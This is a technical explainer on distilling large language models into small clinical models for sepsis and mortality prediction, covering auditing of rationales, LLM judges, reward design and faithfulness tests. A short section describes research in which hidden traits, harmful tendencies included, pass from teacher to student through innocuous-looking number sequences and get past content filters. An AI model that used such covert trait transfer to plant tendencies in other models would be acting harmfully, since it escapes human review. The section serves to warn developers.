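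Neither the matcher nor the numerical script detects omissions, because both start from what the teacher wrote. A second program has to start from the record instead. It could list the findings a clinician considers too important to omit, such as a creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dL within two days, and search the teacher's analysis for each one. For the 76-year-old man, a rule about the ratio of arterial oxygen pressure to inspired oxygen would have flagged the missing discussion of his lungs. Wu and colleagues include that ratio among their 42 variables, but the printed record gives only the two numbers needed to calculate it.

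When a text fails a check, it is better to have the teacher rewrite the faulty sentence and then run the checks again than to discard the text, because longer texts are more likely to contain an error. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a text with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and one with 40 claims has a 55% chance. If longer texts tend to describe sicker patients, discarding every faulty text would leave the student with mostly easy cases.

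### Using a second model as a judge

A language model can read the whole text and recognise that "kidney failure" and "renal failure" mean the same thing, but the result depends heavily on its instructions. Jang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to look for invented facts in their trained student's rationales. They instructed it to "be lenient", to accept rounding, mild exaggeration and imperfect timing, and to pass the text if in doubt. The 1.3% of rationales that failed therefore had severe errors, and the rate for all errors could be much higher.

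One failed rationale described a patient's troponin, a marker of heart damage, as "not elevated", although nobody had measured it. The error is easy to miss because the sentence sounds reassuring and contains no number.

The same prompt tells the judge to accept interpretations such as "stable" or "shock" if the measurements reasonably support them, and not to assess whether the prediction is medically correct. Those instructions are suitable for finding invented facts, but a judge following them could easily accept the wrong definition of septic shock. A developer who wants to find several kinds of error should ask the judge about each separately.

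Jang and colleagues ran this test on P12, where GPT-5.1 was both the teacher and the judge, so it was assessing a student trained on its own writing. If GPT-5.1 misinterprets a laboratory value, it may write the mistake as the teacher and approve it as the judge. A model from another company is less likely to make the same mistakes, though it may still share some.

Jang and colleagues also compared model judges with clinicians. For 30 patients, three models and two clinicians scored TRIAGE's rationales and explanations derived from a specialised network. The models and clinicians agreed on which was better in all 30 cases for consistency and helpfulness, and in 28 for correctness. But the comparison was easy, since the clinicians' scores averaged 4.48 out of 5 for TRIAGE and 3.07 for the network's explanations. The agreement therefore doesn't show that a model can find one wrong sentence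 in a good text. When the models used the clinicians' scoring guide, their scores barely differed between methods, so the models needed a more detailed guide.

A developer can directly measure how well a judge detects errors by planting some. They could take 200 texts that clinicians have checked, change one fact in each of 100, and count how many changes the judge finds and how many unchanged texts it rejects. The planted errors should cover all six kinds, and the results should be reported separately for each, because a judge might find nearly every invented value but hardly any wrong definitions.

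Suppose 5% of 10,000 texts contain a serious error, and the judge finds 80% of these but also rejects 5% of the good texts. It then rejects 400 bad texts and 475 good ones. Of the 9,125 texts that remain, 100 are still wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to 1.1%. More than half of the rejected texts were good, which is another reason to correct texts instead of discarding them. Even at a rate of 1.1%, the remaining errors may be more harmful if they all repeat one mistake, because the student could learn it as a rule, whereas it would learn little from scattered errors.

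### Claims about causes

After the 76-year-old man received fluid, his MAP rose and his lactate fell, which SepsisAgent's student described as evidence of "effective resuscitation". Lactate can also fall as a patient recovers for other reasons, so the fluid may have helped less than this description suggests, though a doctor might well write the same. The teacher is especially likely to write such claims when it has to justify a treatment the doctor has already chosen.

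One automatic approach is to keep the causal claims a teacher makes repeatedly. *Augur* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this to train a small forecasting model on data such as air quality and wind power. The teacher draws several diagrams of which variables affect which others, and *Augur* keeps the one that shares the most links with the rest. It also scores each written summary by the proportion of its causal claims that appear in the diagram, with a penalty for length. Only summaries that score high enough go into the training data.

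Keeping only the claims that the teacher makes consistently helps remove random mistakes, but the remaining claims can still be false. In intensive care, patients on high doses of noradrenaline die more often, mainly because doctors give high doses to the sickest patients. A teacher given only doses and deaths could conclude every time that noradrenaline causes the deaths, and the filter would keep that claim.

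Cui and colleagues also don't allow loops in the diagrams, which is a problem for medical use. If the teacher draws a loop, it must remove the link it judges least plausible, even when every link is real. For example, low blood pressure leads doctors to raise the noradrenaline dose, and the higher dose raises blood pressure. To show both effects without a loop, a diagram for intensive care would need separate entries for blood pressure before and after the change in dose.

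For training texts, avoiding causal wording is probably safer than trying to establish causes. The teacher can write that lactate fell after the patient received fluid, and it can explain that noradrenaline generally raises blood pressure, which is well established. A program can search for phrases such as "because of", "led to" and "in response to" and send the sentences containing them back for rewriting. It will flag many harmless sentences, but a second model can filter those out.

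### How many texts clinicians should read

Clinicians can find errors that the automatic checks miss, but they can read only a small share of 100,000 texts. If they find no errors in a random sample of n texts, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a random sample of 300 texts contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate of the whole set is about 1%, because a set with that error rate would still produce an error-free sample about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). For an error-free sample of n texts, the limit is approximately 3/n.

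| Texts read, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong texts this allows among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

If the clinicians find three errors in 300 texts, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%. At five minutes per text, reading 300 takes 25 hours, which most projects can manage. Reading 3,000 takes more than six working weeks.

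These figures assume that the reader notices every error. A clinician who notices 70% of errors and finds none in 300 texts has ruled out only error rates above about 1.4%. The ratings two clinicians gave to rationales for Jang and colleagues are a reason for caution, because their agreement on medical correctness was just 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The low figure is partly a statistical effect, since one clinician gave the top score to 87.5% of the rationales and left little variation to compare. However, a reader who gives nearly every text the top score is also of little use for finding errors.

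The instructions said that the clinicians could consult the patient's record "when needed". In an audit, they should have to consult it every time, because a sentence about a normal troponin can look fine even if the test was never done. Specific yes-or-no questions are also likely to work better than a general score. A reviewer could answer whether every value is in the record, whether the statement about shock is right, and whether the text leaves out anything that would change the treatment. Two clinicians should read some of the same texts independently, to show how much each one misses.

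Wu and colleagues used expert reviewers, but only after the system was finished. Two doctors and two people with master's degrees in medicine, all from emergency medicine, checked cases of excessive treatment by the system and by other models in a sample of 241 patient episodes. If they had checked as many of the teacher's texts and found no errors, they could have ruled out an error rate above about 1.2%.

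A random sample can miss an error that affects a small group of patients. If the teacher is always wrong about a group that makes up 0.5% of the texts, a random sample of 300 texts has a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of including none from that group. Developers should take extra samples from the groups where they expect errors. For SepsisAgent, these would include patients whose MAP is at target on a vasopressor, patients with old or filled-in lactate values, and patients whose doctors departed from the guidelines. Combining these extra samples with the random sample would distort the overall error rate, so their results have to stay separate.

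The best time for the first review is after the teacher has written a few hundred texts, when correcting the prompt takes very little work. The clinicians then need to review a new sample written with the corrected prompt, because a new instruction can fix one error and introduce another.

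## Training the smaller model and what passes to it from the teacher

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce the teacher's texts, including any errors that the checks missed. All three medical systems then use reinforcement learning, which scores texts that the student writes itself. Reinforcement learning can correct an inherited error only if the error affects the score.

### The fine-tuning loss

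Let x be a patient's record and y₁ to y_J the tokens of the teacher's text about that patient. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σⱼ log p_θ(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Each term measures how improbable the student found the teacher's next token, given the record and the teacher's text up to that point. During training, the student's raw score z_v for each candidate token v moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope is

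∂L/∂z_v = p_θ(v) − 1 if the teacher wrote v, and p_θ(v) if it did not.

Neither expression depends on whether the teacher's token is true. Suppose the teacher writes that the invented 68-year-old woman is passing 0.86 mL of urine per kilogram per hour, when the true rate is 0.21. If the student gave "0.86" a probability of 10% (treating the number as one token), training pushes that probability up as strongly as it would have pushed up a correct "0.21" that also started at 10%.

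The loss also weights every token equally, so a comma counts as much as the patient's outcome. TRIAGE's training texts end in a single token, 0 or 1, that records this outcome. In a text of 400 tokens, that token contributes one of the 400 terms in the loss.

Whether an error in the training texts becomes a habit in the student depends more on how consistently the teacher makes it than on how many texts contain it. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match how often the teacher writes each thing in similar situations. If the teacher fails to divide urine output by four in a random 2% of its texts, the student ideally learns to make the same error about 2% of the time. If the teacher always describes patients with a MAP of 68 on noradrenaline as "not in septic shock", the student learns to do so every time.

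A developer can give each token its own weight in the sum. Setting the weights to zero for a sentence that failed a check stops the student from learning to write it. But the sentence stays in the context for the tokens that follow, so the student may learn to draw conclusions from a false premise. Having the teacher rewrite the sentence avoids this.

### SepsisAgent's three stages

Wu and colleagues begin by fine-tuning all the parameters of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 100,000 of GPT-4.1's analyses. They make two passes through the data with 256 examples per update, for a total of roughly 780 updates.

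The second stage trains the student on about 1,000 longer texts in which GPT-4.1 uses a clinical world model, a simulator that predicts how a patient will respond to treatment. The student learns to propose up to three combinations of fluid and vasopressor, read the predicted results, try other combinations if necessary, and then prescribe one. Two passes through these texts take only about 31 updates, at 64 examples per update.

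The world model is a small network trained on MIMIC-IV patients. It condenses a patient's data from earlier four-hour steps into a running summary, then predicts the next vital signs and laboratory results for a given treatment. A second output predicts whether the patient will die within 90 days, with an AUROC of 0.804 and an AUPRC of 0.663. About a third of the patients died within that time, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.33.

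In the third stage, the student treats simulated patients and learns from the results. Wu and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), as do the other two medical systems. The student writes several answers for the same patient, and each answer j gets a reward Rⱼ. Its advantage is the difference from the average of the group:

Aⱼ = Rⱼ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)

Training makes the tokens of answers with above-average rewards more probable and those of answers with below-average rewards less probable. Many versions also divide each reward's difference from the average by the spread of the rewards. This step uses no text from GPT-4.1.

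SepsisAgent's reward is +15 if the simulated patient survives and −15 if the patient dies. Breaking the sepsis guidelines subtracts 10 points, and querying the simulator repeatedly without reaching a decision subtracts 5. Smaller penalties apply when the patient worsens between steps. If lactate enters the formula in its usual units, a rise of 1 mmol/L subtracts 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.5, which is far more than the 0.125 subtracted for a one-point rise in the SOFA score, a measure of overall organ failure.

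None of these terms evaluates the written analysis. If an answer describes failing kidneys as healthy but specifies a treatment after which the simulated patient survives, training reinforces the false description along with the treatment.

The table shows how the system's performance changed after each stage. The three value columns estimate from past records how patients would have fared under the system's choices, and higher is better. The last two columns give the system's AUPRC for predicting death in hospital and the need for vasopressors when it has no access to the simulator.

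| Training completed | Follows guidelines | Unsafe choices | Value (DR) | Value (WIS) | Value (WPDIS) | Death | Vasopressors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 2.75% | 7.79 | 7.34 | 18.76 | 0.450 | 0.617 |
| Teacher's analyses | 88.0% | 1.09% | 9.21 | 7.17 | 19.56 | 0.503 | 0.651 |
| + simulator texts | 96.9% | 0.51% | 8.99 | 6.81 | 19.61 | 0.466 | 0.637 |
| + reinforcement learning | 98.0% | 0.22% | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 | 0.535 | 0.688 |

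Guideline adherence rose mostly in the first two stages. The second stage added almost nine percentage points in only 31 updates, which seems too large a gain to come from new medical knowledge. Part of the gain may come from access to the simulator and a prompt containing the rules. With both, GPT-4.1-mini rose from 80.6% to 94.0% without any training. The last stage penalises violations directly, so its further small gain is unsurprising. The share of unsafe choices fell at every stage, and it is a more independent measure because Wu and colleagues never used it in training.

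By two of the three estimates, most of the gain in estimated treatment value came from reinforcement learning, the third training stage. By WIS, reinforcement learning accounts for the whole gain, since the first two stages lowered the value. By WPDIS, it accounts for 82% of the gain. By DR, the teacher's analyses contributed more than reinforcement learning did, 1.42 of the total gain of 2.22.

The predictions improved after the first stage and declined after the second, perhaps because that stage concentrated on 1,000 examples of a different task. They were best after the third stage, which doesn't train the student to make these predictions. Wu and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the student has learned how patients change over time. The simulator had learned from real patients' deaths, so some of that information could have reached the student through the rewards.

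The simulator is in effect the student's second teacher, so its errors can pass to the student. For example, if it wrongly treated noradrenaline as the cause of some deaths among the very sick patients who receive it, it would reward the student for withholding the drug. Wu and colleagues tried a more accurate simulator based on a transformer, the network design behind language models. With this simulator, the student's estimated value was higher under DR (12.06) and WIS (12.10) but lower under WPDIS (22.10). These results are consistent with the simulator's quality limiting the student, but not conclusive.

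### Where the student's predictive skill comes from

TRIAGE is a better test of the teacher's contribution, because Jang and colleagues also trained a student without any teacher text. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B had an AUPRC of 0.267 on P12. Training on the patients' outcomes alone raised this to 0.534, above the 0.493 of its teacher, GPT-5.1. Adding GPT-5.1's two-sided rationales raised it to 0.564, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.590. Training on outcomes alone thus accounts for about 83% of the total improvement.

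The difference is even larger on P19. GPT-5.1 was weak at predicting sepsis, with an AUPRC of 0.093 against 0.040 for random guessing. Yet the student trained on its rationales reached 0.522 before reinforcement learning and 0.538 after. The student did so much better than the teacher that it must have learned mainly from the labels.

The student does learn a way of writing from the teacher. The two clinicians rated GPT-5.1's explanations 4.68 out of 5 on average and the student's 4.48. For medical correctness alone, the scores were 4.60 and 4.35. The student predicted deaths better than its teacher but still wrote slightly worse explanations, though most of the difference in ratings came from one of the clinicians.

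Teacher text could be more valuable where a hospital has few labelled patients. Jang and colleagues repeated the supervised stage with 1% of the P12 training set, which is about 96 patients and perhaps 14 deaths. The student's AUPRC was 0.400, compared with 0.353 for the specialised network GRU-D. With 5% of the training set, the scores were 0.490 and 0.480. The evidence is weak because the results with 1% varied by about 0.05 between data splits. It is also unclear how much the teacher contributed and how much came from medical knowledge that Qwen3-4B already had. A comparison with a student trained only on the outcomes of the same 96 patients would show this.

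GLoC-EHR's results are less favourable to rationales. The table gives the unweighted average score of Shin and Kim's student model, based on Qwen3-1.7B, across its three prediction tasks.

| Version of the student | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the teacher's rationales | 0.658 | 0.201 |
| Then trained with reinforcement learning | 0.866 | 0.482 |
| Trained to answer directly, without reasons | 0.873 | 0.524 |

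Training on the rationales alone produced a poor predictor. Reinforcement learning then raised its AUROC almost to that of the version that gives no reasons, but a clear gap in AUPRC remained. Writing reasons made predictions slightly worse here and only slightly better in TRIAGE, so better prediction is not a strong argument for training on rationales in either system.

The rationales may not be the only reason the result was as low as 0.658. Shin and Kim used only about 2,500 of them, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, while the direct version could learn from the outcomes of the full training set. Training a direct version on the same 2,500 cases would show how much the small number of examples matters. The form of the student's answers probably also contributed.

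### How reasoning removes graded risks

Before a language model answers a yes-or-no question, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. Jang and colleagues use the probability of "yes" as the patient's risk score. In a preliminary study, they asked gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B whether each of 3,228 patients from MIMIC-III would die in hospital. When the models answered immediately, their confidence (the larger of the two probabilities) was spread between 0.5 and 1.

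When the models reasoned first, their confidence moved close to 1. The lowest value gpt-oss-120b gave any patient was 0.9998. This risk polarisation leaves a hospital with little more than two groups of patients, those predicted to die and those predicted to survive. Staff can't use these values to decide which of 20 patients predicted to die they should see first.

Jang and colleagues identify two causes of the extreme confidence. First, the reasoning often ends with a prediction, such as that the patient is likely to die, and the final answer repeats it. They found such endings in 71.7% of gpt-oss-120b's texts and 44.1% of Qwen3-14B's. Second, the reasoning tends to present evidence for only one outcome. The predictions can't fully explain the confidence, because more than a quarter of gpt-oss-120b's texts had none and the confidence was still at least 0.9998 for every patient.

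The model may still be uncertain about a patient, but the score from a single run doesn't show it. As with the 100 patients with identical records, the uncertainty is over which argument the model happens to write.

Polarisation also makes rankings worse. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, half have a 10% risk of death and half have a 50% risk. A model that estimates and reports these risks exactly has an AUROC of 0.74. If it instead reports 1 with a probability equal to each patient's risk and 0 otherwise, its AUROC falls to 0.60, although its underlying estimates are the same.

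Something like this seems to have happened to GLoC-EHR. After fine-tuning on the rationales, 99.8% of the student's answer probabilities were below 0.02 or above 0.98. The teacher had been given each outcome and argued for it, so every training text supported the answer at its end, and the student saw no examples of a convincing argument for death that was wrong. However, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B also gave polarised probabilities without training on such rationales, so filtering the training texts may not prevent the polarisation.

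### How reinforcement learning restored them

After reinforcement learning, only 31% of GLoC-EHR's answer probabilities were that extreme. The student now wrote its own reasoning, which sometimes led to the wrong answer. Alongside the reward, Shin and Kim added a loss on the final answer alone, equal to −log of the probability given to the true outcome. When the student's reasoning points to death but the patient survives, the loss is 6.9 if the student gave survival a probability of 0.001, and 1.6 if it gave 0.2. This trains the student to avoid extreme probabilities even after a one-sided argument.

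The separate loss on the final answer also applies when all the student's answers for a patient make the same prediction. In GRPO, an answer has an advantage only if it scores differently from the others in its group. If all four of GLoC-EHR's answers predict survival, the reward for a correct prediction cancels out, and the student learns nothing from it.

TRIAGE uses a similar loss and a reward designed for ranking patients. The reward is based on log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 for a risk of 50% and 1 for a risk of 73%. A text about a patient who died should produce log-odds at least 1 higher than the average for each survivor in the same batch. The reward is the negative of the mean squared shortfall. Suppose the text gives log-odds of −1, a risk of 27%, and the batch contains two survivors with averages of −3 and −0.5. The text's log-odds are 2 above the first average, so there is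 no shortfall, and 0.5 below the second, so the shortfall is 1.5. The reward is −(0 + 1.5²)/2, or about −1.1.

Over the five collections, reinforcement learning cut TRIAGE's mean calibration error from 0.180 to 0.038 and raised its mean AUPRC from 0.553 to 0.574. Part of the calibration gain probably comes simply from a change in the mix of patients per batch. During fine-tuning, half the patients in every batch had the outcome, whereas reinforcement learning batches kept the real proportions. On P12, where 14.2% of patients die, balancing the batches multiplies the odds of death in the training data by about 6 (0.858/0.142). A student that learned perfectly from such data would give a patient with a true risk of 5% a score of 24%, and one with a risk of 14.2% a score of 50%.

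Dividing the odds by 6 afterwards would undo this with almost no computation. A fair comparison would apply that correction to the fine-tuned student before measuring what reinforcement learning adds to calibration. The correction wouldn't change the ranking of the patients, so it can't explain the higher AUPRC.

Jang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, the log-probability of the true outcome for each patient separately. On P12, calibration error fell from 0.246 to 0.087 with this reward and to 0.079 with the ranking reward. AUPRC rose from 0.596 to 0.625 and 0.644, respectively. The simpler reward therefore produced most of the calibration gain, while comparing patients helped with ranking.

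### What a reward for correct answers leaves unchanged

Better predictions don't make the written reasons more accurate. Each GLoC-EHR response begins with a list of findings. After rationale fine-tuning, 58% of these findings were unsupported, meaning the automatic matcher found nothing like them in the patient's record. Shin and Kim then trained one version with rewards for correct answers and proper format but none for evidence. Its predictions were as good as the full system's, with an AUROC of 0.867, but 58% of its findings were still unsupported.

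The full system's reward includes an evidence reward. Each finding that matches the record gets a credit of 1 − f, where f is the share of training patients who have the same finding, so a routine test that nearly everyone has gets almost no credit. Repeated and unsupported findings get zero. If S is the total credit divided by the number of findings the student lists, or by four if it lists fewer, the evidence reward is 2S − 1.

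Suppose a student lists six findings. Three are unsupported, and the others occur in 90%, 20% and 10% of patients. The total credit is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.8, S is 0.30, and the evidence reward is −0.40. If the student drops the three unsupported findings, S rises to 0.45 and the reward to −0.10.

With this term and a second loss that tests whether the listed findings alone predict the outcome, the share of unsupported findings fell from 58% to 44%, which is still high. Some of the remaining findings are correct but worded differently, so the matcher misses them. The evidence term also has a small weight, changing the total reward by at most 0.3, while getting the answer right rather than wrong changes it by 2. A developer who cares more about the reasons could increase the weight, though the student might then list only safe, easily matched findings.

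SepsisAgent's reward has no equivalent term. Its reinforcement learning may have improved the treatments without correcting anything in the analyses that doctors would read.

### Confidence and uncertainty

A student can also pick up the teacher's uncertainty. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) examine how this happens in ordinary distillation, where the developer takes one response from the teacher for each case. They distinguish the variety in one student's answers from the differences between students trained separately in the same way. Ideally, the variety in a student's answers would match the teacher's own uncertainty, and there would be no differences between students. They find that training on single responses makes each student's answers too uniform while leaving the students different from one another.

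The fine-tuning loss may be the reason. Suppose the teacher would recommend a low level of fluid in 60% of its responses about a patient and a medium level in 40%. If the developer samples one response and it recommends "medium", the loss for that patient is lowest when the student gives "medium" a probability of 100%. With many nearly identical patients in the training set, the samples would average out to 60% low and 40% medium. But intensive-care patients differ in dozens of measurements, and a student trained on the same texts several times can memorise them.

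Cui and Pei calculate exactly how much students differ in linear regression. If the teacher's answers contain random noise with variance σ², the student's fitted coefficients have variance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the table of training inputs, so doubling the noise variance doubles the variance between students. In an experiment on house prices, they trained 1,000 students at each noise level and found this proportional growth for linear models. For neural networks, the differences grew faster than the noise.

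One remedy is to use several teacher responses per case. Averaging k responses divides the variance of the noise by k, so four responses leave a quarter of it. Cui and Pei report that their corrections also reduced invented content when they distilled language models. Written analyses can't be averaged, but a developer can put several different ones into the training set. TRIAGE does this for some patients. Jang and colleagues collected three rationales per outcome for each patient who died (six for each sepsis patient in P19) but only one for the others. They did so to balance the classes, and the greater variety of rationales for sicker patients was a side effect.

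There is less direct evidence that a teacher's overconfidence passes to its student. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained teachers to be bad to learn from. They used reinforcement learning to make the writing of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B less like a small model's while preserving the teachers' accuracy. On one set of mathematics problems, the Qwen teacher's score rose from 0.625 to 0.651, while the score of its student, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 0.526 to 0.215.

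The damaged students often gave fluent but false answers to factual questions. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the teachers had learned to guess confidently when rewarded for correct answers, and that the students copied the guessing without having the knowledge. This is a hypothesis based on reading the failures of students with unusual teachers. The earlier experiment, in which students learned to state their confidence, gives more direct evidence because each student largely reproduced the errors of its source.

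The teacher's test scores did not predict the damage, which is the more useful result for a hospital project. An accurate teacher can still be a poor choice for a particular student. Before buying 100,000 analyses, a developer could train small trial students on 1,000 texts from each candidate teacher and compare them.

Zhan and colleagues also found that a teacher used to grade a student's writing can rate an incorrect solution above a correct one. They compared the probabilities that the teacher assigned to correct and incorrect solutions a student had written to the same question. Gemma-3-12B gave the incorrect solution the higher probability in 23% of cases on the easier mathematics problems, and Qwen3-32B did so in 66% of cases on a set of hard knowledge questions. A larger teacher helped only a little, and sometimes not at all. None of these tests involved patients, but they are a reason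 not to assume that a strong model will rate a correct analysis above a plausible wrong one.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In the cases so far, a reader could in principle find the problem in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that some traits can pass from teacher to student without any visible sign in the text. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers then named that animal as its favourite much more often than before. Harmful tendencies also passed to the student, even after the researchers filtered the numbers for suspicious content.

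The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same underlying model. This is probably because small changes to a model's parameters leave traces in everything it writes, and only a model with nearly the same parameters responds to those traces in the same way. SepsisAgent's student, Qwen3-4B, is probably safe from this effect because its teacher, GPT-4.1, comes from a different company. So is TRIAGE's student, whose teachers were GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2. GLoC-EHR's teacher and student are both Qwen models, but they differ enormously in size, so they can't have started from the same model.

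The risk is greater when a developer uses a copy of the student as the teacher, or has one version of a hospital's model write training data for the next. Checking the text for medical errors wouldn't reveal a transferred trait such as a preference for agreeing with the doctor. The developer would have to test the student for such traits directly.

Damage can spread to other subjects too. When Zhan and colleagues altered their teachers only on mathematics problems, the students also failed at general-knowledge questions. Gemma-3-4B's score on everyday-knowledge questions fell from 0.689 to 0.088 after training, while its teacher still scored 0.780. So a student that passes tests on sepsis may have become worse at something nobody tested, such as answering in a fixed format when told to.

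### Inherited errors and errors that arise in the student

How to fix a student model's mistake depends on where it came from. Better teacher texts won't help if the student is too small for the task, and a larger student may copy the teacher's errors even more closely. To help find the source, a developer can give data from the same new patients to the teacher, the small model before training and the trained student, then check all three sets of texts in the same way.

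| Teacher makes the error | Small model before training | Trained student | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | inherited from the teacher |
| no | yes | yes | a weakness that training didn't remove |
| no | no | yes | a side effect of the training |
| yes | yes | yes | unclear without a student trained on corrected texts |

The phrase "the ground truth" in the rare-disease student's answers is a clear inherited error, because the student learned it from the teacher's texts.

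Zhan and colleagues found errors that seem to be side effects of training. They looked at questions that the students had mostly answered correctly before training with the altered teachers and failed afterwards. In some, the student reached the right answer, began to check it again and then changed it to a wrong one. When the researchers gave the teacher the same opening text, it kept the right answer in 89% to 95% of cases. Since the teacher rarely made this mistake and the student could answer the questions before, the training itself had made the student unstable.

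A milder form of this problem can affect any student that learns only from a teacher's text. During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from a passage the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own writing, which may already contain a mistake of a kind the teacher seldom made. The student has therefore had little training in recovering from such mistakes. Jang and colleagues give this as a reason for their second stage, in which TRIAGE learns from its own texts.

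GLoC-EHR's unsupported findings probably originate mostly in the student. The teacher read the record as text, and its rationales passed a check of their content. The student receives the record as 64 vectors that summarise the observed period (the whole stay for predicting readmission, the first 24 hours for predicting death or a long stay) and up to 64 more for individual events, so it might name findings that are typical of similar patients but that this patient didn't have. The limit of 64 events doesn't seem to be the main cause, because a version with only the summary vectors had about the same share of unsupported findings, 43%. Running the matcher on the teacher's rationales would show how many of the student's unsupported findings are actually paraphrases or mistakes inherited from the teacher.

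The student model's size had a modest effect on TRIAGE's predictions. Before reinforcement learning, students based on Qwen3 reached an AUPRC on P12 of 0.538 with 1.7 billion parameters, 0.564 with 4 billion and 0.560 with 8 billion. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.545. Scores varied by about 0.02 between data splits, so there is no sign that a model with more than 4 billion parameters would help a hospital rank patients by risk more accurately. Larger students might still make fewer mistakes in their written reasons, which this comparison didn't measure.

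SepsisAgent's most troubling errors, such as missing the 76-year-old man's rise in creatinine, are harder to trace. GPT-4.1 may have made the same mistake in the training texts, or SepsisAgent, as a small model, may have missed one number in a long record. Running GPT-4.1 on the same patient would help show which explanation is right.

The student also uses the teacher's narrow definition of septic shock, but that definition appears in both the training texts and the student's prompt, so either could be the source. A developer could test this by putting the Sepsis-3 definition in the prompt and presenting a patient with a MAP of 68 on noradrenaline and a lactate of 3.0 despite enough fluid. If the student diagnoses septic shock, correcting the prompt is enough. If it still writes "not in septic shock", it has learned the old definition from the training texts, and the developer has to correct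 those and retrain it.

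## Testing the smaller model before anyone relies on it

The trained smaller model needs testing on patients who were not in its training data. Checks on its text take the least effort, so it makes sense to start there. They can show whether the findings in a rationale appear in the patient's record and whether the model's answer depends on those findings. Treatment recommendations are much harder to test.

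### Whether the record supports the text

Jang and colleagues report severe hallucinations in 1.3% of 1,000 TRIAGE rationales, while Shin and Kim report that 44% of GLoC-EHR's findings are unsupported, down from 58% before reinforcement learning. The two figures can't be compared, so they don't show that GLoC-EHR invents findings more often than TRIAGE.

The 1.3% and 44% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of whole rationales and the second is a share of individual findings. After reinforcement learning, GLoC-EHR lists an average of 7.8 findings per response, of which about 3.4 match nothing in the record. If unsupported findings occurred independently, about 99% of responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.56^7.8). If each TRIAGE rationale made 12 claims, 13 severe errors in 1,000 rationales would affect about 0.1% of claims.

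Using the same unit therefore makes the gap look even wider, but the two checks differ in strictness. TRIAGE's judge was lenient, so 1.3% is probably too low, while GLoC-EHR's matcher rejects some correct paraphrases, so 44% is probably too high. The tasks also differ, because TRIAGE's student can copy a number from its input text, whereas GLoC-EHR's student has to put vectors into words.

For a fair comparison, clinicians could check 200 randomly chosen claims from each system against the records, using the same rules. It would also help to measure how often findings match the wrong patient's record, because a finding such as "low sodium" is true of many people in intensive care. If 30% of a student's findings matched another patient's record, a support rate of 56% would be much less impressive.

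A model can also improve its support rate by listing fewer findings. GLoC-EHR's lists did get shorter during reinforcement learning, from 10.1 findings to 7.8, but the number of different supported findings rose slightly, from 3.9 to 4.2 (or from 2.3 to 2.7 with a stricter matching threshold). So the improvement didn't come only from leaving findings out.

Some unsupported claims matter more than others. TRIAGE wrote that one patient's consciousness score had stayed at 8 or above, although the score had fallen to 3. It put his risk of death at exactly 50%, and he survived. The support check can't show whether the false statement lowered that estimate. To find out, a developer has to test faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasons determine the answer.

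### Whether the answer depends on the stated reasons

To test faithfulness, Jang and colleagues took 1,000 patients and selected a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the sentences in each rationale for the predicted outcome. They erased the measurements behind those sentences from each patient's record and ran TRIAGE again. As a control, they erased the same number of measurements at random.

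They then measured how well the new risk scores separated the patients TRIAGE had originally predicted would die from those it had predicted would survive. Deleting measurements at random made almost no difference. Deleting the cited measurements steadily lowered the agreement with the original predictions. With all of them deleted, agreement fell below chance, meaning that patients originally predicted to survive now tended to get higher risk scores than those predicted to die.

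This shows that the cited measurements matter to the prediction, but it's weaker evidence that the written reasoning does. The invented 68-year-old woman's noradrenaline dose tripled while her urine output fell. Without those two series, her record shows a steady blood pressure and a falling lactate, and she looks much healthier. GRU-D, which writes no reasoning, would probably predict a lower risk too.

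The random control is also rather easy to beat. A P12 patient has about 401 measurements, so deleting 50 at random leaves most series readable, whereas a sentence about a trend can cause the deletion of a whole series. A harder control would delete whole series that the rationale doesn't cite. A separate experiment suggests that TRIAGE would still perform fairly well after such deletions. When Jang and colleagues increased the share of randomly removed variables from 10% to 50%, its AUROC and AUPRC fell by only 6.6 percentage points on average. However, that experiment measured accuracy against real outcomes, not agreement with the original predictions.

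TRIAGE also wrote its rationales again after the evidence for half of the original sentences was removed. A GPT-5.1 judge, which wasn't told which sentences these were, scored how completely each original sentence had disappeared, from 1 (fully retained) to 5 (absent). Sentences whose evidence was removed averaged 4.63, and the others averaged 1.86. So TRIAGE mostly stops making a claim when the data behind it are missing, which is good evidence that its rationales are based on the patient's record rather than on what is typical of such patients.

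Two further tests would examine more directly whether the rationale affects the prediction. The first would repeat the deletions with the student that Jang and colleagues trained to answer without reasons. If its predictions changed just as much, the deletion test would show only that TRIAGE cites informative measurements. The second would keep the patient's record unchanged and edit the rationale, for example by replacing the argument for predicting death with one written about another patient. If the predicted risk hardly changed, the rationale would have little effect on the score.

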